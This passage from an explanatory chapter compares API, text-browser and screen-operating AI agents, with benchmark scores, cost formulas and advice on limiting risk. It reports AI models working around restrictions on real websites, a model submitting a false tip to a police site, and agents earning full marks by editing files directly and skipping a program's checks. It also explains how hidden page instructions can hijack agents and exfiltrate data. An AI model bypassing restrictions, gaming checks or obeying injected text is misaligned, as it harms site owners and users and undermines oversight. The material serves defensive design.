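| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 57.7 |

Adding commands raised these four models' scores by an average of 16 points, and the rest of the design added another 7. The weakest models gained the most, which suggests that they could already write commands well but were poor at clicking. GPT-6 Astra, the best at clicking, still rose from 67.1 to 75.7, and its share of fully completed tasks rose from 36.6% to 46.3%.

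Unlike a list of actions, a program can make its next step depend on what has just happened. Zhou and colleagues describe a run in which Astra's program copied an email draft out of a window, compared it with a saved version, and clicked "Send" only if the two matched. In the museum example, a program could record the first few rows, choose 2025, wait until the rows changed and then copy the figure, which would keep the agent from copying the 2024 figure by mistake. The program has to read the rows as text, though, so it needs the accessibility tree or the page's underlying structure. With screenshots alone, it has to stop so that the model can look at the screen.

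Because the test mostly checks the final state, an agent can get full marks by editing a file directly, even if a real user would have wanted the change made through the program, with its usual checks.

### Wrong answers and wrong actions

A user can check a research agent's report for errors before relying on it, but an agent that operates software can mistakenly send an email or submit a form before anyone reviews the action. Accuracy scores don't measure this damage, because a run can complete its task and still cause harm, like the one that published a code repository with a secret key inside.

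The earlier formula for the cost of a question, $c + (1-p)W$, therefore needs another term for an agent that acts:

$$c + (1-p)\,W + q\,D$$

Here $q$ is the chance of a harmful side effect and $D$ is the cost of fixing it. Suppose an agent files supplier forms at $0.50 each, and one run in 200 sends a form to the wrong company, which costs $400 to fix. The last term is then $2 per form, four times the cost of running the agent. Few published tests measure $q$, so developers have to estimate it from trial runs.

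Anthropic's October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes such side effects. Claude models acted on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, in ways nobody intended. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

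An agent can send a false tip without operating a screen, by using a text browser that fills in fields and clicks buttons or a tool that calls a website's programming interface. The important distinction is whether the agent has permission to change things. A deep research agent that can only search and fetch pages is safer, but not completely safe, because opening some links triggers an action, such as confirming a subscription.

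Developers can reduce the risk by giving the agent an account with few rights and requiring approval for irreversible actions. Qwen-UI-Agent has a separate action for asking the user before payments and other consequential steps. In *OpenGCUA*, the model has to write a short statement of purpose before each program. One statement summarised a 64-line program as updating the status of 29 sales leads without changing the customers' details, which is much easier to approve than the code. Approval requests should be rare, since people who have to approve every click soon stop reading them.

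### Instructions hidden in pages

Prompt injection makes both kinds of agent more dangerous. A language model receives the user's request and the pages it reads as one stream of text. Developers mark which part is which and train the model to obey only the user, but this training works most of the time, not always. Someone who controls a page can therefore write instructions to the agent, perhaps in a colour that people can't see, and the agent will sometimes follow them.

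The harm that malicious text on a web page can cause depends on what the agent can do. If the agent can only read public pages, the attacker can distort the report, for example by getting a product recommended. If it can also read the user's private files, the attacker may be able to steal information, because an agent can send data to an outsider just by requesting a web address that contains it. If the agent can act, the attacker can try to make it send messages or change settings. Working from screenshots doesn't prevent these attacks, since the text can be part of a picture or an advertisement.

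Published attack success rates vary with the defences and with how hard the testers try. Anthropic reported in August 2025, when it began a trial of its browser extension, that 23.6% of its test attacks succeeded without special defences and 11.2% with them. In November 2025 it reported that about 1% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with newer safeguards. The tests differed and the models are at least a year old, so these figures are only a rough guide to current agents.

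An attack success rate of 1% can still matter at scale. Suppose an agent reads 50 pages per run, one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and 1% of the attacks work. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.005% per run, which is negligible for one user, but a service that handles a million runs would have about 50 successful attacks. The share of hostile pages is the least certain of these assumptions, and it would rise quickly if attackers found the method profitable.

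No model resists every attack, so it is safer to limit what a successful attack can do. An agent that reads the open web shouldn't also have both access to private documents and permission to send messages. When a job needs all three, the developer can split it between two agents. One reads the outside pages and passes only specific fields, such as a date and an amount, to the other, which acts.

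### Choosing for three jobs

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, a comparative study of the two designs, also proposes criteria for choosing between them and describes cases where a mixture works best. The measurements above suggest this order of questions:

1. Does a data service, a file or a set of commands provide what the job needs? If so, use it.
2. If not, is the information in the text of pages that a search engine can find? Then search and fetch are enough.
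3. Does it appear only after a click or in the results of a form? Use a text browser for those pages.
4. Is it in a picture? Send the picture to a model that can read images.
5. Does the job depend on a program that offers nothing but a window? Use a screen agent for that part, and let it run code if possible.
6. Does any step change something? Limit the agent's rights, and have a person approve whatever can't be undone.

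Trying the cheaper method first usually saves money, even if it often fails. At the Mannheim averages, an agent could try crawled search on every job for $0.10 and browse for $0.52 when the search failed. It would spend $0.10 + 0.32 × $0.52 = $0.27 per job and complete 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.57 = 86% of them, at $0.31 per completed job. The real gain would be smaller, because this assumes that jobs where search fails are no harder than average for browsing and that the agent notices every failure, including wrong lists that look complete, which are harder to notice than an empty page.

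The market study for a translation app needs only the first two questions. Its sources are statistics pages and industry reports, and text agents can research the twenty countries in parallel. A screen agent would take more steps to read the same pages. If a key figure is in a chart, one call to a model that reads images will extract it. The agents don't need permission to change anything, so the main risk is a wrong or badly sourced figure. The money saved is best spent on reopening the cited pages to check the figures.

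Suppose a travel site wants the Sunday opening hours of 200 museums. Most museums print them on a page, some show them only after the visitor picks a date, and a few show them in a photo of a poster. If each museum costs as much and takes as long as a Mannheim shopping job, browsing all 200 sites one after another would cost $104 and take 16 hours. Fetching first and browsing only for the 40 museums where that fails would cost about $41 and take 6 hours. The calendar pages are often booking pages, so the text browser should be able to pick a date but not to press "Reserve". The developer can enforce this in the harness by blocking the request that submits a booking.

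An expense claim on an old company portal raises the fifth and sixth questions. Code can match the receipts with the bank statement, but the portal has only a graphical interface, so a screen agent has to fill in the form. Even GPT-6 Astra with both interfaces fully completed fewer than half of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks it attempted, so the employee should expect to correct some claims. The agent's account should be able to save drafts but not submit them. The receipts arrive by email from outsiders, and any of them could contain instructions aimed at the agent, so a separate model with no access to the portal should read them and pass on only the date, the amount and the supplier's name. The employee should then check the draft and submit it.
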